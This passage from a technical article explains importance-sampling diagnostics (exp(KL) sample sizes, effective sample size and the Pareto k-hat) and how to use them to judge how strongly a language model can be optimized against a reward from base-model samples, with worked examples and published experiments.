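where ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square of f under the target and P is a probability under the target. They prove a similar bound for self-normalized averages.

The other half concerns smaller samples, with n = exp(KL − t). Let f be 1 for responses whose log-weight is at most KL − t/2, and 0 for the rest. With probability at least 1 − e^{−t/2}, every sampled response has f = 1, so the self-normalized estimate is exactly 1. But if log-weights concentrate around the KL divergence, the true average of f is close to 0.

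Coin flips illustrate the gap between the two rules. If the base distribution is 100 flips of a fair coin and the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, exp(KL) is about 3,700, while C is about 2.8 million.

The concentration condition matters a lot at the sample sizes a team can practically draw. In the normal example at s/β = 3, the log-weight under the target has mean 4.5 and standard deviation 3. The required sample size is 90 at the mean, but ranges from about 4 to 1,800 within one standard deviation of it. The upper bound doesn't help either, since its factor in parentheses is still 0.35 at n = 15 million. (Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds.) As s/β increases, the standard deviation of the log-weight becomes small relative to its mean, but by then exp(KL) is too many samples to draw.

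With pass/fail rewards, the condition can hold exactly or fail badly. As β approaches zero, all of the target's responses have the same weight, so the log-weight does not vary, and exp(KL) and C are both 100. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) makes the same observation about sampling rare events and attributes the sharpness of the threshold to the variance of the log-weight. But at a weight ratio of 100, the target is split almost evenly between successes, which have a weight of about 50, and failures, which have a weight of about 0.5. In this case exp(KL) is only 5, and five draws from the base model contain no success 95% of the time.

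The coverage profile is enough to decide such cases. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) study sequences of increasingly hard problems. They prove, without any assumption about concentration, that the average weight in the sample approaches its correct value of 1 if and only if w/n tends to zero for responses drawn from the target. In terms of the coverage profile, this means that Cov_{εn} must tend to zero for every fixed ε > 0.

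This condition is about limits, but the profile is informative at a fixed sample size too. For the normal example at s/β = 3:

| n | Cov_n |
|---|---|
| 90 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 8,103 | 6.7% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% |

Half of the target's responses are at least 90 times rarer under the base model than under the target, so 90 draws are too few for almost any purpose. But the ESS rule counts 1,000 draws as about an eighth of one sample, which is too pessimistic for a team that can accept missing a fifth of the target.

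C is better justified as a guide for a team that wants protection against the worst choice of f. Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove that sample sizes much smaller than C must fail for some bounded f, but they assume that weights under the target do not vary too much around their average. Pass/fail rewards with β near zero meet that assumption, while the normal example at s/β = 3 violates it by a wide margin.

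### The objection to variance-based diagnostics

A team that does not know C has to estimate it, but Chatterjee and Diaconis doubt that this can work. They criticize the common practice of estimating the variance of a weighted average from the sample and stopping once the estimate is small. They prove that for any tolerance ε there is a sample size, depending only on ε, by which the estimated variance falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The same sample size applies to every base distribution and target, including pairs so far apart that the weighted average is still badly wrong.

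The proof uses a sample size of around 10^303 for ε = 0.1, so the theorem matters in principle rather than in practice. The coin-flip example shows the problem at practical sample sizes. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small as the sample grew to a million, which was misleading about the actual error.

Chatterjee and Diaconis say they have no proof for self-normalized diagnostics such as ESS, but their explanation of the failure still applies. A diagnostic that is itself an importance sampling estimate will probably be wrong in the same situations as the estimate it is supposed to check, and ESS/n is an importance sampling estimate of 1/C. In the normal example at s/β = 3, n/C is 0.12 for 1,000 draws. The computed ESS cannot fall below 1 and would typically be around 12, roughly 100 times too high, because the responses that make C large are not in the sample.

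An ESS of 12 out of 1,000 is still a clear warning that a few responses dominate the team's estimates, but the team can't conclude from it that C is about 80.

### What the formula leaves out

Elvira and colleagues go further and doubt that the formula is even a reasonable approximation to Kong's original ratio. Their main complaint is that the same weights can serve one purpose well and another badly. The refund example, with 1,000 samples and a weight ratio of 100, shows how large the differences can be. These values of Kong's ratio use the variance from step 2 and skip the assumption in step 3:

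| What the team estimates under the target | Kong's ratio |
|---|---|
| Share of responses that correct the mistake | 40 |
| Share that correct it and apologize (half of corrections do) | 24 |
| Average of a score that is +1 for half of the failures, −1 for the other half and 0 for corrections | 1,990 |

The formula gives 39 in every row. This is nearly right for the success rate but too high for the apologies, which depend on about five responses. In the last row, the ratio exceeds 1,000 because the base model produces failures about twice as often as the target, so it is better to study failures by sampling from the base model. The formula always gives a value between 1 and n, even when the true variance is infinite and Kong's ratio is zero.

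When rewards are normally distributed and f is the reward itself, the term dropped in step 3 makes the true ratio smaller than n/C by a factor of 1 + s²/β², which is 2 at s/β = 1 and 10 at s/β = 3. High rewards come with high weights, so the assumption that the two are unrelated fails for the reward, the quantity developers most want to know. Elvira and colleagues simulated this case with 4, 16 and 256 samples, moving the two distributions up to three standard deviations apart. The formula overestimated the true ratio every time, and the error grew as the distributions separated. When they changed the width of the base distribution instead, the formula was sometimes too low. A low ESS therefore does not always mean that importance sampling has failed, contrary to a common belief.

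In another of their examples, the target equals the base distribution, so all weights are equal and ESS is n. But the relative error in estimating the probability of a rare event still grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. In another, a team resamples its responses in proportion to their weights and then resets the weights to be equal. ESS returns to n, even if the new set consists of n copies of one response.

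As a partial remedy, they propose multiplying each weight by |f(y_i)| before applying the formula. When estimating the share of responses that correct the mistake and apologize, a sample with five such responses then has an ESS of 5. This is more realistic than 39, but the team has to recompute it for each quantity it estimates. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, with error bounds for self-normalized averages that require good coverage of both the target and the target reweighted by f.

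### Measures based on the largest weight and on entropy

Other summaries of the weights share the same scale from 1 to n. The simplest is 1/max_i v_i, the reciprocal of the largest normalized weight. Another is the perplexity, exp(−Σ_i v_i log v_i), which is the exponential of the entropy of the weights. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, show that these and the standard ESS belong to one family:

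ESS_a = (Σ_i v_i^a)^{1/(1−a)}

Perplexity is the limit as a approaches 1, the standard formula has a = 2, and the largest-weight measure is the limit as a goes to infinity. Ecologists use the same family to count species, where lowering a gives rare species more influence. ESS_a never increases with a, so the largest-weight measure is the strictest of the three, though it is never below the square root of the standard ESS.

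For ten successes and 990 failures, the three measures are:

| Weight of a success relative to a failure | Largest weight | Standard ESS | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 374 | 973 | 990 |
| 7.4 | 144 | 737 | 926 |
| 100 | 20 | 39 | 197 |
| 22,026 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.5 |

All three fall toward the number of successes, but at different speeds. At a ratio of 100, perplexity is five times the standard ESS because it counts the many failures with small weights more heavily. That makes it misleading for a team interested in the successes.

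*Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (Martino, Elvira and Louzada, 2016) compared such measures with Kong's ratio in simulations. With normal distributions of equal width and up to two standard deviations apart, the ratio for the mean lay between the largest-weight measure and the standard ESS. In the harder cases with 1,000 samples, the largest-weight measure was closer to the ratio. When the simulations varied the width instead and used only five samples, none of the measures followed the ratio well.

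Thresholds do not carry over from one measure to another. When Martino and colleagues drew sets of 1,000 normalized weights uniformly at random, the largest-weight measure averaged 14% of n, the standard ESS 50% and perplexity 66%. Particle filtering, which tracks a changing quantity with weighted samples, commonly uses a cutoff of n/2 for the standard ESS. That cutoff would be far too strict for the largest-weight measure.

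Chatterjee and Diaconis also favor the largest weight. They propose averaging max_i v_i over repeated samples of size n and accepting n once the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. A team can determine this average as precisely as it likes by repeating the experiment, and the average, unlike an estimated variance, is not an importance sampling estimate. With a success rate of 1% and a weight ratio of 100, the refund team would need about 5,000 responses per sample to meet the 0.01 threshold. In the coin-flip example, the average showed that small samples were inadequate, but the estimated variance did not.

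They prove that a small average is necessary for accurate estimates but give a case in which it is not sufficient. In that case, the base distribution is uniform over N items, and the target puts slightly more than half of its probability on one of them. A sample much smaller than N will almost certainly miss that item, so all the sampled weights will be equal and every measure in the family will equal n. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2026) calls such a high value a "fake ESS".

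## The Pareto tail diagnostic

In the normal example at s/β = 3, ESS came out about 100 times too high because the responses with the largest weights were not in the sample. A team can judge whether much larger weights are likely to be missing by looking at how sharply the largest weights in its sample increase from one to the next. If the top three are 50, 55 and 60, the next thousand responses will probably not include a weight of 10,000. If they are 50, 400 and 3,000, the next thousand may well include one. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) bases a diagnostic on this idea. It fits a distribution to the largest weights and reports the distribution's estimated shape, k-hat, which is high when a few weights dominate the total.

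### The distribution of the largest weights

Suppose the team picks a high cutoff u and keeps only the weights above it. In the 1970s, Pickands and, separately, Balkema and de Haan proved that such weights approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, under conditions that most textbook continuous distributions meet. In this distribution, the share of weights above y is

P(w > y | w > u) = (1 + k(y − u)/σ)^(−1/k)

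Here σ sets the scale and k sets the shape. At k = 0 the formula becomes exp(−(y − u)/σ).

The result resembles the central limit theorem, in which averages of many different variables approach a normal distribution. The generalized Pareto distribution plays the normal distribution's role here because, if the weights above u follow it, the weights above any higher cutoff do too, with a different σ but the same k. So k describes the tail regardless of which cutoff the team chooses.

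When k is positive, the share of weights above y eventually falls like y^(−1/k), and the average of w^a is finite only if a is less than 1/k. This determines which of the quantities from earlier sections exist:

| k | Largest weights | Finite averages |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Have an upper limit | All powers of w |
| 0 | Thin out exponentially | All powers of w |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | Thin out as a power law | Mean and variance, so C is finite |
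| From 0.5 to just below 1 | Thin out as a power law | Mean only, so C is infinite |
| 1 or more | Thin out as a power law | Not even the mean |

The last row cannot describe true importance weights, because they always average 1 under the base model, but a fitted k can still exceed 1. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) expresses the same facts using Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. The divergence is finite for every order below 1/k, and the divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of C. Multiplying every weight by a constant leaves k unchanged, so the team can use exp(r/β) without knowing Z(x).

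### Why a sample hides an infinite variance

Any finite sample of weights has a finite variance, whatever distribution it came from, so the ESS formula gives a value between 1 and n at any sample size. If k is 0.5 or more, the sample variance tends to grow as the team draws more responses. At k = 0.7, for example, ten times as many responses typically give about 2.5 times the variance.

Exactly Pareto weights, with P(w > y) = y^(−1/k) up to a constant factor, make it easy to calculate what is missing. The largest of n such weights is typically around n^k. Responses with larger weights than that have a share n^(k−1) of the target policy's probability:

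| n | k = 0.5 | k = 0.7 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 25% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 13% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 32% |

At k = 0.9, a sample of 1,000 typically misses half of the target. The average of the sampled weights is then usually too low, but occasionally an enormous weight makes it far too high. Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021) repeated such a simulation 10,000 times in *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference*. When k was above 0.7, even the average of a million weights fell far below the true mean.

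### Pareto smoothed importance sampling

The procedure estimates k and uses the fit to make weighted averages more stable. For n weights (Vehtari and colleagues write S for n), it has six steps:

1. Sort the weights and take the M largest, where M = min(n/5, 3√n), rounded down. This gives 20 weights for n = 100 and 94 for n = 1,000.
2. Use the largest of the remaining weights as the cutoff u.
3. Fit k and σ to the M weights with a fast approximate Bayesian method by Zhang and Stephens. Then pull the estimate of k toward 0.5, as if ten extra weights supported that value: k-hat = (M · k + 10 · 0.5)/(M + 10).
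4. Replace the M weights, in order, with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution. The z-th smallest becomes u + (σ/k) · [(1 − (z − ½)/M)^(−k) − 1].
5. If a replacement exceeds the largest original weight, lower it to that weight.
6. Compute weighted averages with the new weights, and warn that they are unreliable if k-hat exceeds min(1 − 1/log₁₀ n, 0.7).

Step 4 makes the largest weights depend less on chance. In nine out of ten samples of 1,000 exactly Pareto weights with k = 0.7, the largest weight is between 11 and 192 times the cutoff before smoothing. If the fit recovers k and σ correctly, the largest smoothed weight is at most 39 times the cutoff. Vehtari and colleagues prove that the variance of an idealized version of the method goes to zero as n grows, even when the original weights have infinite variance. However, smoothing adds some bias.

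An older remedy, which Ionides proposed in 2008, caps every weight at √n times the average weight. In simulations, smoothing had a smaller error than the cap except in a few cases where k was close to 0.5. Neither method can add a response that the base model did not produce.

A team that wants only the diagnostic can stop after step 3. The estimate is noisy, since the standard error of a fitted k is about (1 + k)/√M when M is large. A k-hat of 0.6 from 1,000 responses is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9. With 100 responses, step 3 also pulls the estimate toward 0.5 by giving that value a third of the total weight, so a raw estimate of 1 becomes 0.83 and a raw estimate of 0 becomes 0.17.

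### Where the thresholds come from

For k clearly above 0.5, the error of the smoothed average shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(k−1), the quantity in the table above. Requiring it to be at most 10% gives a minimum sample size:

n ≥ 10^(1/(1−k))

Solving for k gives the threshold 1 − 1/log₁₀ n. Vehtari and colleagues describe the 10% as an ad hoc choice that matched their simulations. For exactly Pareto weights, it is the share of the target that a sample typically misses at the threshold.

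| n | 1 − 1/log₁₀ n | Threshold after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2,200 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The cap at 0.7 has a separate justification. Below 0.7, most of the error is random variation, which the usual standard error reflects, but above 0.7 most of it is bias at every sample size, and the standard error is too small. A team with 100,000 responses and a k-hat of 0.75 may have an accurate estimate, but it cannot reliably tell how accurate it is.

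The number of responses needed also rises steeply around this point. The formula gives 100 responses at k = 0.5, about 2,150 at k = 0.7, and ten billion at k = 0.9. Halving the error takes about ten times as many responses at k = 0.7 and about 1,000 times as many at k = 0.9.

Before 2024, the recommended thresholds for k-hat were 0.5 and 0.7 regardless of sample size. A k-hat of 0.6 from 100 responses counted as usable then, but it does not under the current rule. The documentation of Stan, a widely used platform for Bayesian statistics, advises users with this result to increase the sample beyond 2,200, where a k-hat of 0.6 would be acceptable. It warns of large bias when k-hat is between 0.7 and 1, and treats the estimate and its standard error as not well defined when k-hat is 1 or higher.

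k-hat also shows when to distrust ESS. According to R Documentation's *Diagnostics for Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS)*, the ESS of the smoothed weights is too optimistic whenever k-hat exceeds the threshold. A stricter limit applies to a team that wants to estimate C. If w has tail shape k, then w² has tail shape 2k, and Dhaka and colleagues expect an average of w² to become unreliable once 2k exceeds 0.7. ESS/n is therefore a dependable estimate of 1/C only when k-hat is below about 0.35.

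Chatterjee and Diaconis asked for a diagnostic that is not itself an importance sampling estimate, and Vehtari and colleagues present k-hat as one. They also compare the sample size required by their Pareto rule with exp(KL), the sample size that Chatterjee and Diaconis derived. As k approaches 1, the logarithm of the required sample size grows like 1/(1 − k) under both rules, but at practical values of k the two sample sizes differ greatly. For exactly Pareto weights with k = 0.7, exp(KL) is about 3, while the Pareto rule requires about 2,150. The exp(KL) rule does not apply in this case because the log-weight varies too much under the target, with a standard deviation twice its mean.

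### An exponential reward

Suppose the base model's rewards for a prompt have an exponential tail with rate θ, so that P(r > t) = exp(−θt). The unnormalized weight exp(r/β) exceeds y when r exceeds β log y, which gives

P(exp(r/β) > y) = exp(−θβ log y) = y^(−θβ)

The weights are exactly Pareto, with k = 1/(θβ). Under the target, rewards are again exponential, with rate θ − 1/β, and their average is the base model's average divided by 1 − k. For θ = 2, where the base model's average reward is 0.5:

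| β | k | Average reward under the target | C | Minimum n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.1 | 22 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | infinite | 100 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.75 | infinite | 3,200 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 3 | infinite | 1 million |
| 0.5 | 1 | no target exists | – | – |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 turns a problem solvable with 100 responses into one with no solution, because Z(x) becomes infinite and dividing by it no longer defines a policy. C becomes infinite earlier, at β = 1, but the weighted averages don't change abruptly at that point. A team that required a finite C would give up there, even though optimization has only doubled the average reward and a modest sample is still enough.

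Vehtari and colleagues simulated this case in different notation. With θ = 3 and β = 0.5, k is 0.67, and the average k-hat of the weights was also 0.67. They then applied the same fit to each weight multiplied by the quantity to be averaged. The k-hat was 0.79 for the average reward and 0.93 for the average squared reward. Over the range that a sample covers, these products have an even heavier tail than the weights. Vehtari and colleagues recommend calculating this second k-hat for any quantity that can take large values, and relying on the higher of the two.

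The exponential tail is a borderline case. If high rewards become rare more slowly than exponentially, Z(x) is infinite at every β. If they become rare faster, as normally distributed rewards do, the true k is 0 at every β and C is always finite.

A k-hat from a normal sample will still be positive, because over any limited range the weights look much like a power law. One can calculate the shape that matches the tail at a single point. For n = 1,000, these shapes at the cutoff and near the largest weight are:

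| s/β | At the cutoff | Near the largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The fitted value should lie between the two columns. At s/β = 3, nearly half of the target's responses have rewards above the highest reward in a typical sample of 1,000, and the team will probably see a k-hat well above the threshold of 0.67. At s/β = 2, k-hat could fall on either side of the threshold. Larger samples reach further into the tail, where the shape is closer to 0, but the shape declines so slowly that at s/β = 3 it is still 0.9 at the cutoff with a million responses.

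### Bounded rewards

Many rewards for language models have a maximum, such as a score between 0 and 1. For any β above zero, the weights are then bounded too, so all their moments are finite and the true k is at most 0. A positive k-hat is therefore wrong as an estimate of the true k. It can only describe how the weights behave at the sample size the team used.

That description is often what the team needs. Suppose rewards have an exponential tail with θ = 20, cut off at 1, and β is 1/16. Without the cutoff, k would be 0.8. The unnormalized weight exp(r/β) can reach about 8.9 million, but a reward close to 1 has a probability of around one in a billion. The highest reward among 1,000 responses is typically about 0.35, which has a weight of about 250. The sample is therefore practically the same as one from a tail with no cutoff, and k-hat should come out near 0.8. The warning is correct,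 because about 24% of the target's responses have rewards above 0.35.

If rewards are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best reward among 1,000 responses will be around 0.999, close to the maximum of 1. The largest weights therefore bunch up just below their upper limit, and k-hat is negative.

Vehtari and colleagues tested k-hat on bounded weights using two bell-shaped distributions with slightly different tails. k-hat was 0.64 with 100 draws and fell to −0.28 in the largest samples, once the largest weights drawn came close to the limit. In another example, they kept the sample at 10,000 draws and increased the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024. The weights were still bounded, but the limit rose to about 2 × 10^77, and k-hat rose past 0 and then past 0.7. At 128 dimensions, only a few of the 10,000 weights were large enough to matter.

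They therefore interpret k-hat to mean that the sample is statistically indistinguishable from one drawn from a distribution with that tail shape. This reading is sensible, but it weakens the theoretical argument for the threshold, because the link between k and infinite moments no longer applies when weights are bounded. The claim that samples with a k-hat below 0.7 give good averages is then an empirical one, and it has to be tested on the kind of weights a team actually has.

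### Tied weights

A pass/fail reward gives only two different weights, but the generalized Pareto distribution is continuous, and the convergence proof for the smoothed averages also assumes continuous weights.

Ten of the refund team's 1,000 responses are successes, and each weighs 100 times as much as a failure. The procedure selects the 94 largest weights, which belong to the ten successes and 84 of the failures. The cutoff equals the weight of a failure, so 84 of the selected values lie exactly at the cutoff and the other ten are all equal. The likelihood of these data has no maximum, because for any k above about 0.12 it grows without limit as σ shrinks toward zero. Software may still return an estimate of k, but that estimate depends on the details of the fitting method.

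Whether the team had 200 successes or none, the 94 largest weights would all equal the cutoff. They would all belong to successes in the first case and to failures in the second. Either way, the weights have no spread to fit, so k-hat is undefined both for a base model that succeeds a fifth of the time and for one that may never succeed. Breaking the ties with a little random noise would be worse, because the fit would then describe the noise and give both samples the same reassuring negative value.

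Mai, Quiroz and Tran ran into this problem in *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (2026), where they sampled lists of zeros and ones that indicate which variables to include in a regression. When the same list came up repeatedly, the identical weights could leave k-hat undefined. They report these cases separately and note that an undefined k-hat does not necessarily mean the approximation is poor.

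Scores on a five-point scale and the share of tests a program passes also produce many ties. Scores from a reward model (a neural network that rates responses) usually have enough decimal places to avoid ties, unless the base model often repeats a response word for word. For pass/fail rewards, the number of successes is a better guide than k-hat.

### How well the thresholds work in statistics

The most direct test by Vehtari and colleagues used measurements of 105 proteins in 283 breast cancer tumors. For each protein, they fitted regression models to all the tumors, then used importance weights to estimate how well each model would predict a tumor if that tumor were left out of its data. Refitting every model without each tumor would have taken 125 days, while the weighting took under a minute. They refitted the models for the doubtful cases and compared the results. The standard errors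 were accurate only when k-hat was below 0.7.

k-hat exceeded 0.7 in 352 cases for models that assume normally distributed errors, but in only 53 for models that tolerate outliers. It therefore also pointed to a weakness in the first set of models, which a few unusual tumors influenced strongly.

Yao and colleagues applied k-hat to variational inference, where the approximation corresponds to the base model and the posterior to the target policy. In a regression with 100 variables, k-hat was 0.61 when they ran the fitting procedure with a strict stopping rule and 4.4 when they stopped it early. In a second experiment, they increased the correlation between the variables, which the approximation could not represent. The approximation's error in predicting new data rose sharply at a k-hat of about 0.7. The usual check, the average predictive score, improved over the same range because the prediction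 task became easier.

Yao and colleagues also used k-hat to guide repairs to poor approximations. For a small model of test-preparation programs at eight schools, k-hat was 1.00. Rewriting the model in an equivalent form reduced it to 0.64 and brought the approximation much closer to the posterior. For a cancer classifier with 7,129 variables and 72 patients, k-hat was 9.8, and the approximation had missed one of the posterior's two peaks. They caution that k-hat cannot detect a peak that has no effect on the sampled weights.

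To study problems with many dimensions, Dhaka and colleagues approximated correlated normal distributions in up to 50 dimensions with distributions that ignore the correlation. They calculated the best approximation exactly so that imperfect fitting could not affect the result. When they chose the approximation to cover as much of the target as possible, k-hat rose quickly with the number of dimensions, and so did the bias and variance of the weighted estimates. The rise in k-hat reflected these worsening estimates, though it is sometimes taken as a defect of k-hat.

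They conclude that reweighting almost always improves an approximation, even at a high k-hat, although the result may still be inaccurate. One exception in their own results is a dataset about mesquite bushes, where reweighting lowered the predictive score of one approximation from −2,512 to −5,418, while a slower reference method scored −1,681. In Mai and colleagues' regressions with 1,000 candidate variables, only 16% of the standard variational method's fits had a k-hat of 0.7 or less, and reweighting made its estimates less accurate on average. In regressions with 30 variables, reweighting made the estimates more accurate for every method.

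Vehtari co-wrote all three of the earlier papers, so much of this evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. The study by Mai and colleagues is independent, and it uses lists of zeros and ones, which are closer to text than continuous parameters are.

### Language models

When the target is built from a reward, the weight exp(r/β) depends on the response only through its score. Longer responses, despite their higher dimension, therefore raise k-hat only if they spread the scores further apart relative to β. Length matters more directly when the target is another language model, because each weight is then a product of one ratio per token, or 500 ratios for a 500-token response.

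As of December 2026, no published work appears to validate the k-hat thresholds on language model outputs. Research on reinforcement learning mostly uses ESS. *PipelineRL* (2025) describes ESS as the common measure of the quality of importance weights, and *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) controls heavy-tailed weights by aiming for a chosen ESS. The weights in both papers compare the model in training with the older version of itself that generated the samples, so they measure how out of date the samples are, not whether the base model covers π*. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail from base-model samples, but it is the tail of the reward scores themselves.

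The closest evidence comes from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, whose estimates of reward gains stabilized more slowly at small β. This fits the Pareto rule's prediction, but an estimate can also look stable because the sample missed the responses that would change it.

Researchers could test the 0.67 threshold directly without much difficulty. They could score 100,000 responses to each of several hundred prompts, treat each prompt's weighted average over all 100,000 as correct, and check whether weighted averages over random subsets of 1,000 become inaccurate as k-hat passes that value. By the Pareto rule, 100,000 responses are enough only up to a k of about 0.8, so researchers could locate the threshold this way but could not measure how large the errors become far above it.

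## Applying the weight diagnostics to language models

ESS and k-hat need only the rewards of sampled responses, so one routine can compute both. For a given prompt, it estimates how small β can get before the samples become a poor substitute for samples from the target policy.

### The procedure for one prompt

1. Fix the number of responses n, for example at 1,000, and draw them independently from the base model. Use the sampling settings planned for the optimization, because a different temperature or a cutoff on unlikely tokens produces a different base distribution.
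2. Score every response.
3. Choose a grid of β values, from weak optimization (large β) to strong (small β).
4. At each β, compute the weights exp((r_i − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward in the sample. Subtracting r_max prevents numerical overflow and does not change the normalized weights.
5. Compute ESS and k-hat from these weights.
6. Start at the largest β and move down until either diagnostic fails. The last β that passed is the result.

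For 1,000 responses, the k-hat threshold is 0.67. ESS has no established minimum in this setting, but 100 is a reasonable choice because, at that value, the standard error of a weighted average is roughly a tenth of the standard deviation of the averaged quantity.

Two of these rules reduce the chance of passing the diagnostics by luck. A team should fix n before sampling, because if it keeps drawing responses until the diagnostics pass, it will sometimes stop on a lucky sample. It should also stop lowering β at the first failure rather than search for the smallest β that passes. ESS always falls as β falls, but k-hat is noisy and can drop back below its threshold at a smaller β.

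Suppose the refund team replaces its pass/fail checker with a reward model, and the scores of the base model's responses to one prompt are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. For 1,000 responses, the formulas for normal rewards predict:

| β | ESS (as n/C) | k-hat | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 779 | about 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 368 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.33 | 105 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.75 |
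| 0.25 | 18 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.4 | 1.50 |

At small β, an actual sample usually gives a higher ESS than n/C, around 12 in the last row. The smallest acceptable β on this grid is 0.33. Drawing ten times as many responses would lower the limit only to about 0.23, a gain of 1.1.

With the original pass/fail checker, k-hat is undefined, and the team should look at the number of successes instead.

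### Cost and many prompts

Steps 1 and 2 take almost all of the compute. For 200 prompts with 1,000 responses each, the team has to generate and score 200,000 responses, or 60 million tokens at 300 tokens per response. Many machines can generate the responses in parallel, and the same set works for every β. If the team changes its reward function, it only has to rescore the existing responses. A new base model requires a new set.

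The team should run the procedure separately on each prompt. If the team pooled the weights of all prompts, those where every response scores well would dominate the total because their exp(r/β) values are larger, whether or not the base model covers the target there.

The same β can also be weak optimization on one prompt and strong on another, because for normally distributed rewards the strength of optimization depends only on s/β, where s is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores. At β = 0.33, a prompt with s = 0.2 keeps an ESS of about 700 out of 1,000, while on a prompt with s = 1 a handful of responses have nearly all the weight.

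A single average would hide this, just as an averaged coverage profile hides prompts with no coverage. A more useful report gives the distribution of the smallest acceptable β across prompts, such as its median and 10th and 90th percentiles, along with the share of prompts that fail at the β the team plans to use. It should also list prompts whose scores hardly vary, because these pass at every β, and some may pass only because the base model produced nothing good.

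### Forecasting the gain in reward

The same weights also give a forecast of what the optimization would achieve. The forecast uses a result by Monteiro Paes and colleagues that appeared earlier in its simplest form, where the gain in average reward equals a covariance under the base model. Their theorem allows two rewards, r for the optimization and r′ for the evaluation:

E_{π*}[r′] − E_{π_ref}[r′] = Cov_{π_ref}(r′, w), with w = exp(r/β)/Z(x)

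This follows because the average of r′ under the target is E_{π_ref}[w · r′]. Since w averages 1 under the base model, subtracting E_{π_ref}[r′] leaves E[w · r′] − E[w] · E[r′], which is the covariance. The team can use this to forecast how optimizing its reward model would change a second reward, such as response length or the ratings from a more expensive human review.

When r′ = r, the gain has a second form. Averaging the earlier expression for the reward, r = β log Z(x) + β log(π*/π_ref), under π* and under π_ref and then subtracting gives

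E_{π*}[r] − E_{π_ref}[r] = β · [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. Earlier work bounded the gain by the square root of a single KL divergence, and only for rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The Jeffreys form is exact for any reward distribution, but it contains averages under π*, which nobody can sample from directly. The covariance form doesn't require samples from π*.

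From n responses, the estimate of the gain is the weighted average minus the plain average:

gain = Σ_i v_i r′_i − (1/n) Σ_i r′_i

where the normalized weights v_i come from r. The definition of this estimator in the paper swaps r and r′ in one term. The theorem and its proof require the version given here. The two versions agree when r′ = r, which was the case in the experiments.

The estimate of the KL divergence uses the same ingredients:

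KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≈ Σ_i v_i r_i/β − log[(1/n) Σ_i exp(r_i/β)]

For the refund team's ten successes and 990 failures at β = 0.2, the estimated reward gain is 0.59 and the estimated KL divergence is 2.1. Repeating the calculation over a grid of β values traces a curve of reward gain against KL divergence. This curve estimates the highest reward gain that any optimization method can reach at each KL divergence, which π* attains.

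Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true values, with errors that shrink like 1/√n when certain averages of squared weights are finite. By their variance formula, with 1,000 responses, the gains in the table above have standard errors of about 0.03 at β = 0.5, 0.09 at β = 0.33 and 0.26 at β = 0.25. The error is therefore about 12% of the 0.75 gain at β = 0.33, the smallest β that passes, and 26% of the gain at β = 0.25.

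### The summarization and safety experiments

The experiments covered the two tasks mentioned earlier. Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters, summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Zephyr-7B responded to the safety prompts from BeaverTails, and the reward model favored safe responses. Both models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions or write summaries, so "base model" here means the starting point of the optimization.

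Monteiro Paes and colleagues drew 10,000 responses per prompt and computed the curve for β between 0.01 and 10. They also trained models with PPO, GRPO and DPO, a method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They tried about 90 combinations of settings in total. The largest gains within the range of KL divergences that the curve covers were:

| | BeaverTails | TL;DR |
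|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.76 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.72 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.12 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.08 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.69 | 0.218 |

The trained models reached between 55% and 77% of the estimated limit. One explanation the researchers offer is that training uses far fewer responses per prompt than best-of-N does. Their GRPO runs used between 4 and 64 at a time.

To find out how many responses the estimates need, they recomputed the curves with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 responses per prompt. The curves for 1,000 and 10,000 nearly overlapped over most of the range, so they conclude that about 1,000 are usually enough. The curves for 10 and 100 were too low and ended too early. The estimates converged slowly at small β (0.05 and 0.1), which matters in practice because their best GRPO run on TL;DR used a penalty of 0.07.

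### Why the estimates stop at the best sampled reward

Both features of the curves for 10 and 100 responses follow from the formulas. The estimated reward under the target is Σ_i v_i r_i, a weighted average of sampled rewards, so it cannot exceed the highest reward in the sample. As β approaches zero, the estimate levels off at that reward, even if unsampled responses have much higher rewards.

The estimated KL divergence has a ceiling too. Since log(n · v_i) equals r_i/β minus the logarithm of the average unnormalized weight, the estimator is the same as

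Σ_i v_i log(n · v_i) = log(n / perplexity)

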